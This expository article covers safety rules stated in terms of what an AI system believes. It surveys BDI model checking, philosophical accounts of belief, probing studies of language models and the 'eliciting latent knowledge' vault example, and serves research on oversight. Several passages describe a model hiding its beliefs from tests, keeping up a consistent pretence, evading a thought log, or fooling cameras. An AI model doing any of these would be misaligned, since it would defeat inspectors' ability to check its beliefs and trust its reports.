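# Reading an AI system's beliefs, and verifying safety rules that refer to them

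## Safety rules stated in terms of what a system believes

Some proposed safety rules for AI systems, called *belief-based specifications*, refer to what the system believes. A typical example is that the system must never take an action it believes to be harmful. Other rules concern behaviour, such as "never open the valve above 80 degrees", or the world, such as "nobody gets hurt". To check whether a system has followed a belief-based specification, an inspector has to know something about the system's internal state. The idea developed in robotics, for programs that store their beliefs as a list anyone can read. Today's AI models contain no such list, and nobody yet has a reliable way to work out what they believe.

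### Specification, verification and neural networks

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. *Verification* means showing that the system meets its specification, by proof or by another argument that covers every relevant case. Engineers often use the word more loosely. In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher also count testing and simulation as verification, and reserve "formal verification" for mathematical methods such as logical proof or an exhaustive search through everything a program can do. A rule containing the word "never" requires verification in the strict sense, because a system that passes a thousand tests could still break the rule in the next one.

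Verification in the strict sense is well established for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that has historically taken experts years. A proof like this is only as good as its specification. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish verification from *validity*, the question of whether a system that meets its specification also behaves as people want. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can meet that requirement by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

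Most current AI systems are *neural networks*. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce an output. The multipliers are the network's *weights*. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the outputs score well. The intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input are its *activations*.

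What is true, what a system believes and what it says can all differ, though they are easily confused. Suppose a route-planning system tells a driver that a bridge will bear a loaded truck. Whether the bridge will bear it depends on the steel. Whether the system believes it will is a fact about the system, and might show in whether it routes other heavy trucks the same way. If a girder has rusted through but the system believes the bridge is sound and says so, it is honest but wrong. If it believes the bridge will fail but says it will hold, it is dishonest, even if the bridge holds.

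### Checking beliefs instead of the world

The belief-based approach began as a way to avoid the difficulty of modelling a robot's surroundings. To show that a robot is safe, engineers would like to prove that nothing bad ever happens. In temporal logic, this is written □¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment" and ¬ means "not". But what happens depends on the robot's surroundings as well as its program, so the proof needs a mathematical model of the surroundings. One standard model, the hybrid automaton, combines the program's discrete steps with differential equations for the physical world.

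Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, first circulated in 2013, raised two objections to this. Hybrid automata scale badly once the robot's decisions become complicated, and the assumptions about the world end up deep inside the model, where the people relying on the proof may never see them. Dennis and colleagues proposed checking the decision-maker alone, without modelling the world. They replaced □¬bad with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes that". In this literature, an *agent* is the component that makes the high-level choices, while a separate control system handles lower-level tasks such as steering and thrust.

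The method works because these agents follow the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) model. The model is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human practical reasoning and first became a working system in 1987 (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020, *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*). A BDI program has a set of beliefs (stored facts, which may be incomplete or false), a set of goals, and a set of plans written in advance by a programmer. Each plan has a trigger, such as a new goal, a guard, which is a condition on the program's beliefs, and a body, which is a series of steps. When the trigger occurs, the program looks for a plan whose guard is true of its current beliefs and carries out the steps in its body, which can include adding or deleting beliefs.

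In such a program, "believes" has an exact meaning. B f is true of an agent if and only if the fact f follows from the agent's stored facts and rules by the inference procedure built into its programming language. A checking tool can therefore test whether B f is true by running the query. Dennis and colleagues used Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a *model checker*, which explores every possible execution of a program and tests a given property against each. AJPF runs on the agent's actual program, not on a simplified copy that might differ from it.

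### The rescue robot

In their simplest example, a robot searches a collapsed building for a survivor. The building is a three-by-three grid, and the robot can detect a person only in its own square. Its goal is to reach a state in which it believes it can leave.

At the start the robot has no belief about its own position, and all nine squares count as unchecked. A plan picks an unchecked square, adds the belief that the robot is there, and sends a move command to the motors. The program then polls the sensors. If they report a person, the robot adds the belief "found" and sends a message to a second robot that lifts rubble. If they report nothing, it adds the belief that this square is empty, replaces its belief about its position with a new one, and moves on. Once it marks the ninth square as empty, a rule lets it conclude that the whole area is empty, and it can leave.

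Dennis and colleagues then checked that, at every moment, if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. In place of real sensors, they used a test environment that randomly returns "person" or "no person" whenever the robot requests sensor data. AJPF explores both possible answers to each request. The property held in every case, so it holds whatever the sensors report. They also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, then for each of the nine squares, it will eventually believe it is there.

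Neither result is about where the survivor actually is. To connect the robot's beliefs to the world, Dennis and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot believes it sees a person exactly when it shares a square with one, that it believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there, and that the person does not move. Together with the property about the nine squares, these assumptions imply that the robot will find the survivor. If the person may move, the proof fails, because the robot and survivor might keep missing each other.

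The assumption about position is more doubtful than it looks. In the listing, the robot adds the belief that it has arrived *before* it issues the command to move. The belief records only an order to the motors, so the robot would hold it even if the wheels were jammed.

Dennis and colleagues also checked a larger program, for satellites flying in formation, which they had already tested in simulation and on hardware. Model checking still found situations the program did not handle, such as news of a broken thruster arriving after the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre, and the programmers added plans to cover them. A check with no thruster failures took ten seconds, but one in which any of three thrusters could fail took an hour and nineteen minutes.

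Two of their other results closely resemble rules people would now like to impose on AI models. The first is that a car with adaptive cruise control accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. The second is about honesty, and says that a satellite tells the lead agent it is holding its assigned position only if it believes that it is. Proving that this message always matches the sender's beliefs took three minutes and fifteen seconds.

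### What the guarantee leaves out

Dennis and colleagues state explicitly that these guarantees cover only the agent's decisions, not the effects of those decisions. If the rescue robot's sensor has failed, the robot could visit nine squares, mark each one empty and leave a survivor under the rubble, and every property that AJPF checked would still hold.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, accept this consequence and defend it. In their view, a robot that misses a buried survivor has made the best decision it could with the information it had, and its program is not incorrect. Their first reason is that nobody will ever have a perfect model of the real world, so a proof about effects always rests on an approximation. Their second is that people already judge one another this way. Someone who considers all the available information and competently picks the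 option that looks safest has behaved safely, even if things go wrong. Aircraft certification, they point out, usually just assumes that the pilot means well, whereas an engineer can check a BDI agent's intentions.

They go further and call it the most crucial part of verifying such a system to show that the agent never *deliberately* makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. This is harder to accept as a general ranking. The person under the rubble is no better off if the robot is mistaken rather than malicious, and for a search robot with a cheap sensor, mistakes are surely the more likely danger. The ranking makes more sense for a system capable of causing harm on purpose, since, as they say, few safeguards would protect people from a vindictive robot. They also see a need to analyze whether the agent's beliefs are accurate, but they treat that as a separate task, and their article covers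 only whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs.

### Three readings of the rule

"The system never takes an action it believes to be harmful" sounds like one rule. Depending on how an engineer writes it down, it can be any of these, where *a* is an action:

- **Believed safe:** if the agent takes *a*, it believes that *a* is safe.
- **Not believed harmful:** if the agent takes *a*, it does not believe that *a* is harmful.
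- **Risk below a threshold:** if the agent takes *a*, the probability it gives to *a* causing harm is below some fixed number, say 1%.

The rules "not believed harmful" and "believed safe" give different results when the agent is ignorant. If an agent has never considered what an action will do, it believes neither that the action is harmful nor that it is safe, so taking the action satisfies the first rule but violates the second. An agent with no beliefs could do anything without breaking the first, weaker rule.

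Dennis and colleagues state one rule in their formula and the other in their explanation of it. The formula, □B¬bad, means that at every moment the agent believes that nothing bad is happening. They explain it as meaning that the agent never believes that something bad happens, which would be □¬B bad. An agent with no belief about whether something bad is happening violates the first rule but satisfies the second. If an agent never believes both a statement and its opposite, the first rule implies the second, but the second still doesn't imply the first.

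The slip doesn't affect their proofs, since each proof uses an exactly stated property, but both versions appear in the work. The cruise-control property is the "believed safe" version, in which the system doesn't accelerate unless it believes it is at a safe distance. Fisher and colleagues instead propose that an agent never intends a goal it believes will eventually lead to something bad. This rules out a goal only when the agent has noticed the problem.

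"Believed safe" is probably preferable for most purposes, but a system can still satisfy it through ignorance. AJPF's property language lets B apply only to simple facts, so nobody can enter B¬bad directly. The programmer has to supply a fact with a name like "safe" and decide when the agent may add it. In the car, the fact comes from a formula for stopping distances that other researchers had proved correct, but it could come from something much weaker. The rescue robot, for example, concludes that the area is empty if it knows of no square that it does not believe to be empty. A robot that knows of no squares at all meets this condition trivially, so it believes the building is empty. This happens because of the *closed-world assumption*, the convention that whatever the program cannot derive, it does not believe. The assumption is convenient in a small grid where the programmer has listed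 everything, but with a rule like this one it also turns a lack of information into a positive belief.

The probability version suits real decisions better, because almost no action is certain to be harmless. Fisher and colleagues had not yet reached it, but they name as future work a rule that the agent never chooses an option it believes is more likely to end badly than the others. This comparative rule behaves differently from a threshold. If every option carries a 10% risk, the comparative rule permits the agent to take any of them, while a 1% threshold forbids them all, including doing nothing.

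A threshold on harm needs the robot's own estimate of a risk, which is different from the probability that the robot will form a certain belief. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Fisher gave an example of the second kind of probability: proving that a robot will, with probability at least 80%, believe that someone has made a request and then intend to reply within 30 seconds. The 80% is the chance that the robot forms this belief and intention. Fisher said that his group could at that time verify either agents or probabilities, and that researchers had not studied combinations of the logics for probability, time, belief and intention in much detail.

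With a threshold of 1%, the readings sort some simple cases like this:

| The agent's state | Believed safe | Not believed harmful | Risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has good evidence, puts the risk at 0.1% | kept | kept | kept |
| Puts the risk at 20% | depends how sure a belief must be | kept | broken |
| Has never considered the consequences | broken | kept | no estimate to check |
| Is certain the action is harmless, and is wrong | kept | kept | kept |

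The bottom row is the dead sensor case again. Rewording the rule doesn't fix this problem, because every version takes the agent's beliefs as given.

### From lists of beliefs to trained networks

The approach soon reached people concerned with AI safety in general. Russell and colleagues took it up in an article accompanying an open letter that drew more than 8,000 signatures. Citing Dennis and colleagues, they wrote that when designers only partly know the environment a system will face, it may be practical to verify that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which avoids having to model the environment. They added that the same lack of knowledge is a reason to build systems that learn, and that learning makes verification harder. The statistical guarantees available for learning systems mostly covered unrealistically simple settings, and even there they required impossibly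 large samples to be meaningful.

Researchers in the BDI tradition knew about this difficulty and designed around it. Fisher and colleagues write that the reasons behind a neural network's actions are often quite opaque, and they prefer agents whose reasons are explicit. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that symbolic components such as BDI agents make a system's executive decisions, with run-time checks as a fallback where the components are opaque. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, apply the same division to a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. A BDI agent chooses the waypoints, and neural networks do narrower jobs such as classifying camera images. Fisher told Muehlhauser that the aim is to keep the agent as small as possible, because the rules stay readable as their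 number grows but the proofs do not scale as well.

In a large language model, the network itself makes the choices. Some recent designs restore explicit records around the network. For example, *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) matches BDI beliefs to an AI agent's world state and memory. But a trained network still reads those records and chooses what to do next.

AJPF checks whether the rescue robot believes there is a person in a given square by querying the robot's stored facts. The programmer fixed what those beliefs were about by writing "human" and "empty" into the code. Nobody did the equivalent for a trained network. Its weights, and the activations it computes for each input, are numbers with no labels to show which statements about the world they stand for. Training rewards good outputs whether or not the network stores its facts separately, or in terms that people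 would recognise. An engineer can still write B in a rule for such a system, but the model checker has nothing to query until somebody supplies a *belief reader*, a procedure that takes the network's internal states or its answers and outputs what the network believes. That person also has to say what it would mean for the output to be right.

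## What it would mean for a neural network to believe something

A belief reader is correct when the system believes what the reader reports, so checking one on a neural network requires deciding what it would mean for the network to believe something. Philosophers have long debated the same question about people, who also have no readable list of beliefs.

### Belief, credence, knowledge and stored information

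A *belief* is the attitude someone has when they take something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) adds that believing requires neither doubt nor reflection. For example, people believe that they have heads, though they rarely think about it. The thing believed is a *proposition*, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so they express a single belief.

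Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to propose drug doses, and a patient's file records an allergy to penicillin. The file contains *stored information* but has no beliefs. If the system believes that the patient is allergic, we would expect it to propose a different antibiotic, warn the nurse and answer "yes" when asked if the patient has any allergies. If it is unsure, it has a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A credence of 0.25 means that it puts the chance of an allergy at one in four. *Knowledge* also requires the belief to be true and to rest on good grounds. If the file belongs to another patient with the same name, the system believes that this patient is allergic but doesn't know it. A belief reader should report what the system believes, whether or not the belief counts as knowledge.

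Inside a network, belief and stored information are hard to tell apart. An engineer might be able to detect a trace of the patient's allergy in the activations, even though the system would have proposed the same dose if the patient had no allergy.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a belief *occurrent* if it is currently active and *dispositional* if it is merely available, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the activations would encode occurrent beliefs and the weights dispositional ones. A rule about harmful actions seems to refer to occurrent beliefs, since it concerns how the system assesses a particular action at the time. But a system could then comply with the rule by never activating its dispositional belief that an action is dangerous.

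### Three accounts of belief

Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some version of *representationalism*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right part in one's thinking. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner language. The thinker must store the sentence and be able to call it up when drawing conclusions or working out how to get something. Philosophers sometimes say such a sentence is in the "belief box", and the belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs used in robotics do contain a component of this kind.

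Fred Dretske, another representationalist, discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them down and away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them. The magnets' function is to indicate a direction, so they represent something. But Dretske thought a believer needs a connected set of such indicators, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour.

*Dispositionalists* think that what is in the head matters only for the behaviour and reactions it supports. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted when they see them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. On this view, having the belief just means having that pattern across a wide variety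 of situations, so an alien with the same pattern and a completely different brain would believe the same thing. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which believing P means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true.

The standard objection is that the same belief is compatible with almost any behaviour. Someone who thinks it is raining and likes getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong might never have shown it. Schwitzgebel answers that private dispositions, such as silent disapproval, also count, and that unusual circumstances can prevent a disposition from showing.

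He defines a reduced notion, *belief\**, for machines that may have no experiences. A language model has the belief\* that P if it consistently says P when asked and often relies on P when P is relevant to something else. It must also rarely deny P or claim ignorance, usually draw the obvious conclusions from P, and give fairly stable answers until new evidence arrives. This test is sensible for a model that doesn't hide what it believes. But a model in the Muscovite's position would fail it, and because the definition leaves out feelings, silent disapproval would not count toward belief\*.

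*Interpretationists*, chiefly Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, start from an observer trying to make sense of behaviour. Dennett noted that people can use physics to predict a diver's path and biology to predict a jogger's pulse, but that they usually predict one another by attributing beliefs and desires and assuming that the person will act rationally on them. If Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions, the belief that a hurricane may be coming would explain all of these actions. On Dennett's view, a system has a belief when attributing it captures a pattern like this simply and fairly accurately. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would have beliefs.

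An interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires together, and several assignments may fit the same behaviour equally well. Dennett and Davidson both concluded that in that case there may be no fact about which assignment is correct.

Whether language models can have beliefs depends partly on the account of belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that they meet key conditions from each of the main theories of representation, but finds inconclusive evidence that they have robust dispositions to act. *AI Wellbeing* reaches a firmer conclusion about language agents, which are systems built on a language model. It concludes that, according to almost all of the theories it considers, they can have beliefs.

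Some researchers object to attributing beliefs to a language model because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and they came to track the truth, at least in some areas, because it helped them reproduce. Training a network to predict text might likewise favor keeping track of what is true. This argument shows only that a network could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein claim no more than that.

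### Turning the accounts into a measurement

Chalmers proposes a research programme called *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions: what it believes, what it aims at and how likely it takes things to be. Finding the concepts in a network is not enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know the whole proposition, we still don't know whether the system has it as a goal, believes it or is supposing it for the sake of argument.

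The long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, a very simple log might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. With a reliable log, an inspector could check a network almost as easily as they could check the rescue robot. Chalmers says nobody yet has broad and reliable techniques for producing a thought log, and that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade it.

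He also avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds. We can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 without crediting it with a mind, and he suggests studying *generalized* attitudes in this undemanding sense. To work out what an internal state represents, researchers can ask what information it carries (what typically causes it) and how the system uses it (what it causes in turn). For example, a unit in a network that is active mainly when a picture contains a cat carries information about cats. If amplifying the unit makes the system talk about cats, that is evidence that the system uses this information.

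The usual way to find out whether a person thinks P more likely than Q is to offer a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money, but engineers can inspect and alter every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a way the model tags a statement as true or false and then uses the tag in working out what to write. They set out four standards for such a representation in language models. Each can be met to a degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

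*Accuracy* requires the decoded representation to be mostly true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes (small classifiers that predict a property from activations) that scored well at telling true statements from false ones, but none of their statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that only correlated with truth in the original statements.

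*Coherence* requires beliefs to be consistent with one another and to stay the same when reworded. Anyone who believes that the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Chalmers gives an example of incoherence from experiments in which researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as if its belief had changed, but it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Coherence alone is not enough to establish belief, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

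*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false can differ even between statements about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity. They regard the standard as practical, since a network could track the truth differently in each subject and still be very hard to read. That would be a serious obstacle for a safety rule, because harm can arise in any subject.

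The last standard, *use*, requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Researchers test this by editing the model's activations. In a hypothetical example they give, an engineer pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and checks whether the model starts recommending a newspaper for the rain. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, report a case where such an edit failed. They could predict quite well from one set of activations how settled a model was on its next move. But when they added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction. They note that other edits might have worked.

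### Whether one degree of belief explains many answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested the interpretationist idea on nine models. If a model has a degree of belief about something, a single number should account for everything the model says and decides about it.

They chose three uncertain questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a particular player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a survey experiment produces the higher average result. For each question, they took 500 cases and presented each case to every model with 16 different prompts. In three of the prompts, they asked how likely the event was. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, and in 12 of those they also stated the stakes. They might tell a model to act if the probability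 is above 20%, or that missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet that wins four points or loses one. These three instructions are equivalent for anyone maximising the expected result.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they used the formula

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*, with β > 0

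where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and α and β are constants fitted to each prompt. Since β is positive, a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to act. The model acts half the time when the log-odds of *z* equals −α/β, which marks its decision threshold, and a large β makes that threshold sharp. Once *z* is fixed, nothing else is allowed to link the 16 answers. These restrictions matter, because with a flexible enough formula a single number could encode any behaviour whatever.

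For new cases, they inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of comparisons put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet. Such effects largely disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and its decision thresholds were close to the ones in its instructions.

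This is encouraging for rules such as "the risk must be below 1%", which make sense only if the system has something like a stable estimate of risk. It is weaker evidence that the system has beliefs in a fuller sense. A spreadsheet that computed a risk score and compared it with a threshold would also pass the test, and Smolin and Wilder agree that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A more practical worry for an inspector is that the number comes entirely from the model's outputs, on tasks that gave it no obvious reason to mislead anyone. A model that kept up the same pretence across all 16 prompts would produce an equally tidy number, but it would describe the pretence.

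### Competing answers inside the model

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models instead, in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to an input and guides the model's output, whether or not the model holds it to be true. In a typical test, the prompt states that the capital of France is New York and then asks what the capital is, so "Paris" and "New York" compete to guide the answer.

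To measure the competition, the researchers copied activations from the model's reasoning into a separate run of the same model and had that run describe them. If the description mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. *Belief dominance* is the share of points, across the layers and steps of the reasoning, where an answer is present. Subtracting the wrong answer's share from the right answer's gives a score that is positive when the right answer is present at more points.

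Over 300 factual questions, the median score for Google's Gemma 3 27B was 0.45 when the prompt contained only the question. A neutral mention of the wrong answer, such as "New York is a city", lowered it to 0.34, and asserting the wrong answer lowered it to −0.35. Attributing the false claim to an anonymous Reddit post gave a median of −0.22, and attributing it to Encyclopaedia Britannica gave −0.40. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then amplified the answer that the model had not chosen. Across two models and two tasks, this shifted the balance toward that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Any shift toward it counted as a success, even if the final answer stayed the same.

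So these representations affect what the model says, but it is less clear that they are beliefs in the ordinary sense. The concept of New York would be active whether the model believed the claim, doubted it, or was just playing along. Gemma's lowest score, −0.49, came when the prompt ordered the model to treat the user's input as authoritative, and obedience explains that score at least as well as belief does.

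### The gap between beliefs and actions

Okcu and colleagues compared a model's probed beliefs, its reported beliefs and its actions. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, moved through a nine-by-nine text maze, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It could see the whole maze at every step. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts. They used probes to read the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also asked it direct questions, such as whether the square to its left was a wall, and estimated from its choices how much it valued each situation.

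The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best available move minus the expected value of the move the model made, where both expected values are calculated using the probed belief. A gap of zero means the model made the best available move given that belief.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Uncertainty of the probed belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
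| Probe correct about the key, in new situations | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe correct about the exact square, in new situations | 34.8% | 13.1% |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its probed beliefs better, although those beliefs had become vaguer. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't improve the moves simply by making the model's beliefs about the maze more precise. The size of the gap between beliefs and moves deserves some caution, because the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, with four moves to choose from. Vaguer beliefs may also shrink the gap by themselves, since averaging over many possible positions makes the moves look more alike.

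The model's own reports give more direct evidence of this. In three decisions where it walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked but chose that direction anyway. In another analysis, its preferred move changed 682 times mid-reasoning, but at least one of its six reports about the maze switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. However, the reports came from separate runs, so the model may have worked out something when asked that it had not used when choosing its move.

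### Hard cases

Suppose a safety rule forbids the model to walk into a wall it believes is there. Whether the model broke this rule depends on the account of belief. A dispositionalist would find a mixed pattern, since the model said the way was blocked but acted as if it were clear. An interpretationist could treat the move as a lapse or decide that the model didn't really believe its report. A representationalist would ask whether information about the wall was active when the model chose its move, and whether the model normally relies on that information.

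If a representation counts as a belief only when it guides the action in question, a system that detects harm and ignores it doesn't count as believing there is harm, so it can't break the rule. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this problem by requiring only that the model *tends* to use the representation.

Suppose a user asks the hospital system to play a careless doctor, and in that role it calls a dangerous dose safe. Schwitzgebel draws a comparison with a method actor preparing a part, whose usual dispositions are temporarily masked. The actor keeps their own beliefs, and the system might likewise still believe that the dose is dangerous. But if the system never left the role, it would show no other dispositions for the role to mask. Interpretationists also have to decide what they are interpreting. Smolin and Wilder note that researchers have variously attributed beliefs to the underlying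 model, a single running instance of it, and the persona it adopts. The careless doctor could have a coherent set of beliefs that the model would drop in its next conversation.

Some of a model's answers change with the wording of the question or from one attempt to the next. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and it answered iron and then cobalt within a single reply. He concluded that models of the time might have beliefs\* about common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not about things like this. Chalmers compares such cases to what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. Schwitzgebel has claimed that dispositionalism handles these cases better than representationalism, but *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) disputes this. How a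 safety rule applies in these cases depends on its wording. If a system only half believes that an action is harmful, the rule "it must believe the action is safe" probably forbids the action, while "it must not believe the action is harmful" may well allow it.

A model can also form a belief while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each run. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the reasoning runs, so the same model can reach different beliefs from the same evidence. In the maze, the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, after six changes on average. A belief-based specification therefore has to state which moment it refers to. A reader applied too early may find no belief about harm, even though the model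 forms one before it acts.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Some philosophers doubt that even people have beliefs. *Eliminativists* such as Paul Churchland have argued that belief belongs to a pre-scientific theory of the mind, and that scientists will abandon it as they abandoned the celestial spheres. Dennett and Davidson's indeterminacy is a less radical worry, but it is more awkward for an inspector. If two belief readers fit all of a network's behaviour equally well but disagree about whether it believed a dose was harmful, an interpretationist may have to say that neither is right. A network might also track the truth in many unrelated ways, with no single representation that deserves to be called a belief.

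A common reply is that the same doubts apply to people. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, describes an audience member objecting when a speaker referred to language models' "beliefs". The speaker answered that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent. Yet attributing beliefs to people works well enough for courts and hospitals to rely on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which beliefs are real in the way the equator is. There is no visible line on the ground, but it can still be true that a country lies on the equator. Schwitzgebel likewise says that attributing a belief\* to a machine "need only be good enough" for the purpose at hand.

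This reply is convincing when the purpose is to explain or predict what a system usually does, but applying a rule that contains the word "never" is far more demanding. A concordance of 0.95 is excellent for forecasting and still leaves mistakes, some of which may occur in cases where someone gets hurt. Indeterminacy doesn't always prevent a verdict, because the many interpretations that fit a system may all imply that it believed this particular dose was dangerous. Where they differ, a cautious inspector could treat the action as a violation if any good interpretation makes it one, though this would produce more false alarms.

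### What "the system believes this is harmful" would mean

Suppose the hospital system has just approved a dangerous dose. The accounts give an inspector different things to establish.

| Account | The system believes the dose is harmful if | What the inspector examines | Where it becomes difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| A representation that is used | an internal state represents the dose as harmful, and the system normally relies on such states | activations, and what happens when someone alters them | the state was there but had no effect this time |
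| A pattern of dispositions | it would warn about the dose, avoid it and draw the obvious conclusions in a wide range of situations | answers and choices in many varied situations | the system hides its view in every situation tested |
| The best interpretation | attributing that belief, together with suitable desires, makes the best sense of its behaviour | the whole record of its behaviour | two interpretations fit equally well |

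An interpretationist can't tell from the approval alone what the system believed. The system may have wanted to help and believed the dose was safe, or it may have believed the dose was dangerous and not cared. Only its behaviour in other situations can show which. A dispositionalist could test the system on similar patients, and would probably get the right answer if the system had no reason to behave differently during the test.

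But if the system behaves in every test as if it believed such doses were safe, only the representational account, of these accounts, gives the inspector something besides behavior to examine. The inspector would then have to find a state that represents *harmful* in roughly the rule's sense and show that the system relies on that state.

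## Honest answers and answers an evaluator would accept

Instead of reading a network's activations, an inspector could ask the system what it believes. This works only if the system gives *honest answers*, which state what the system takes to be most likely. Developers can reward answers they judge to be good, but they will judge wrongly on some questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a system to report what it believes even about matters its developers can't check. Researchers call this problem ELK, after the report's title.

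### The diamond in the vault

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a huge number of sensors and traps, and an AI system operates them because people can't work out which combinations will stop a thief. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a network that takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video scores well.

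Since the system searches for good videos, it may find a plan that produces a good video but a bad outcome. It might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a photo of the diamond in front of the lens. Extra cameras would help, but a more capable system might find a way to fool those too. Christiano and colleagues don't want people to be in a permanent contest with their own security system.

They would rather get the information from the predictor. If the camera is going to show a photo, they argue, the predictor must in some sense know about the photo, or it couldn't predict the video correctly. The argument is weaker if the deception is perfect, because a predictor might learn that certain actions always lead to a picture of a diamond without representing where the real one went. One of the signs of knowledge they list addresses this case. Some feature of the predictor's computation should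 track the fact in question, and that tracking should improve the predictions.

To extract this knowledge, the developers add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They let a weaker AI run the vault, so that people can tell what happened in every case, and train the reporter until its answers match those people's answers. They hope it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

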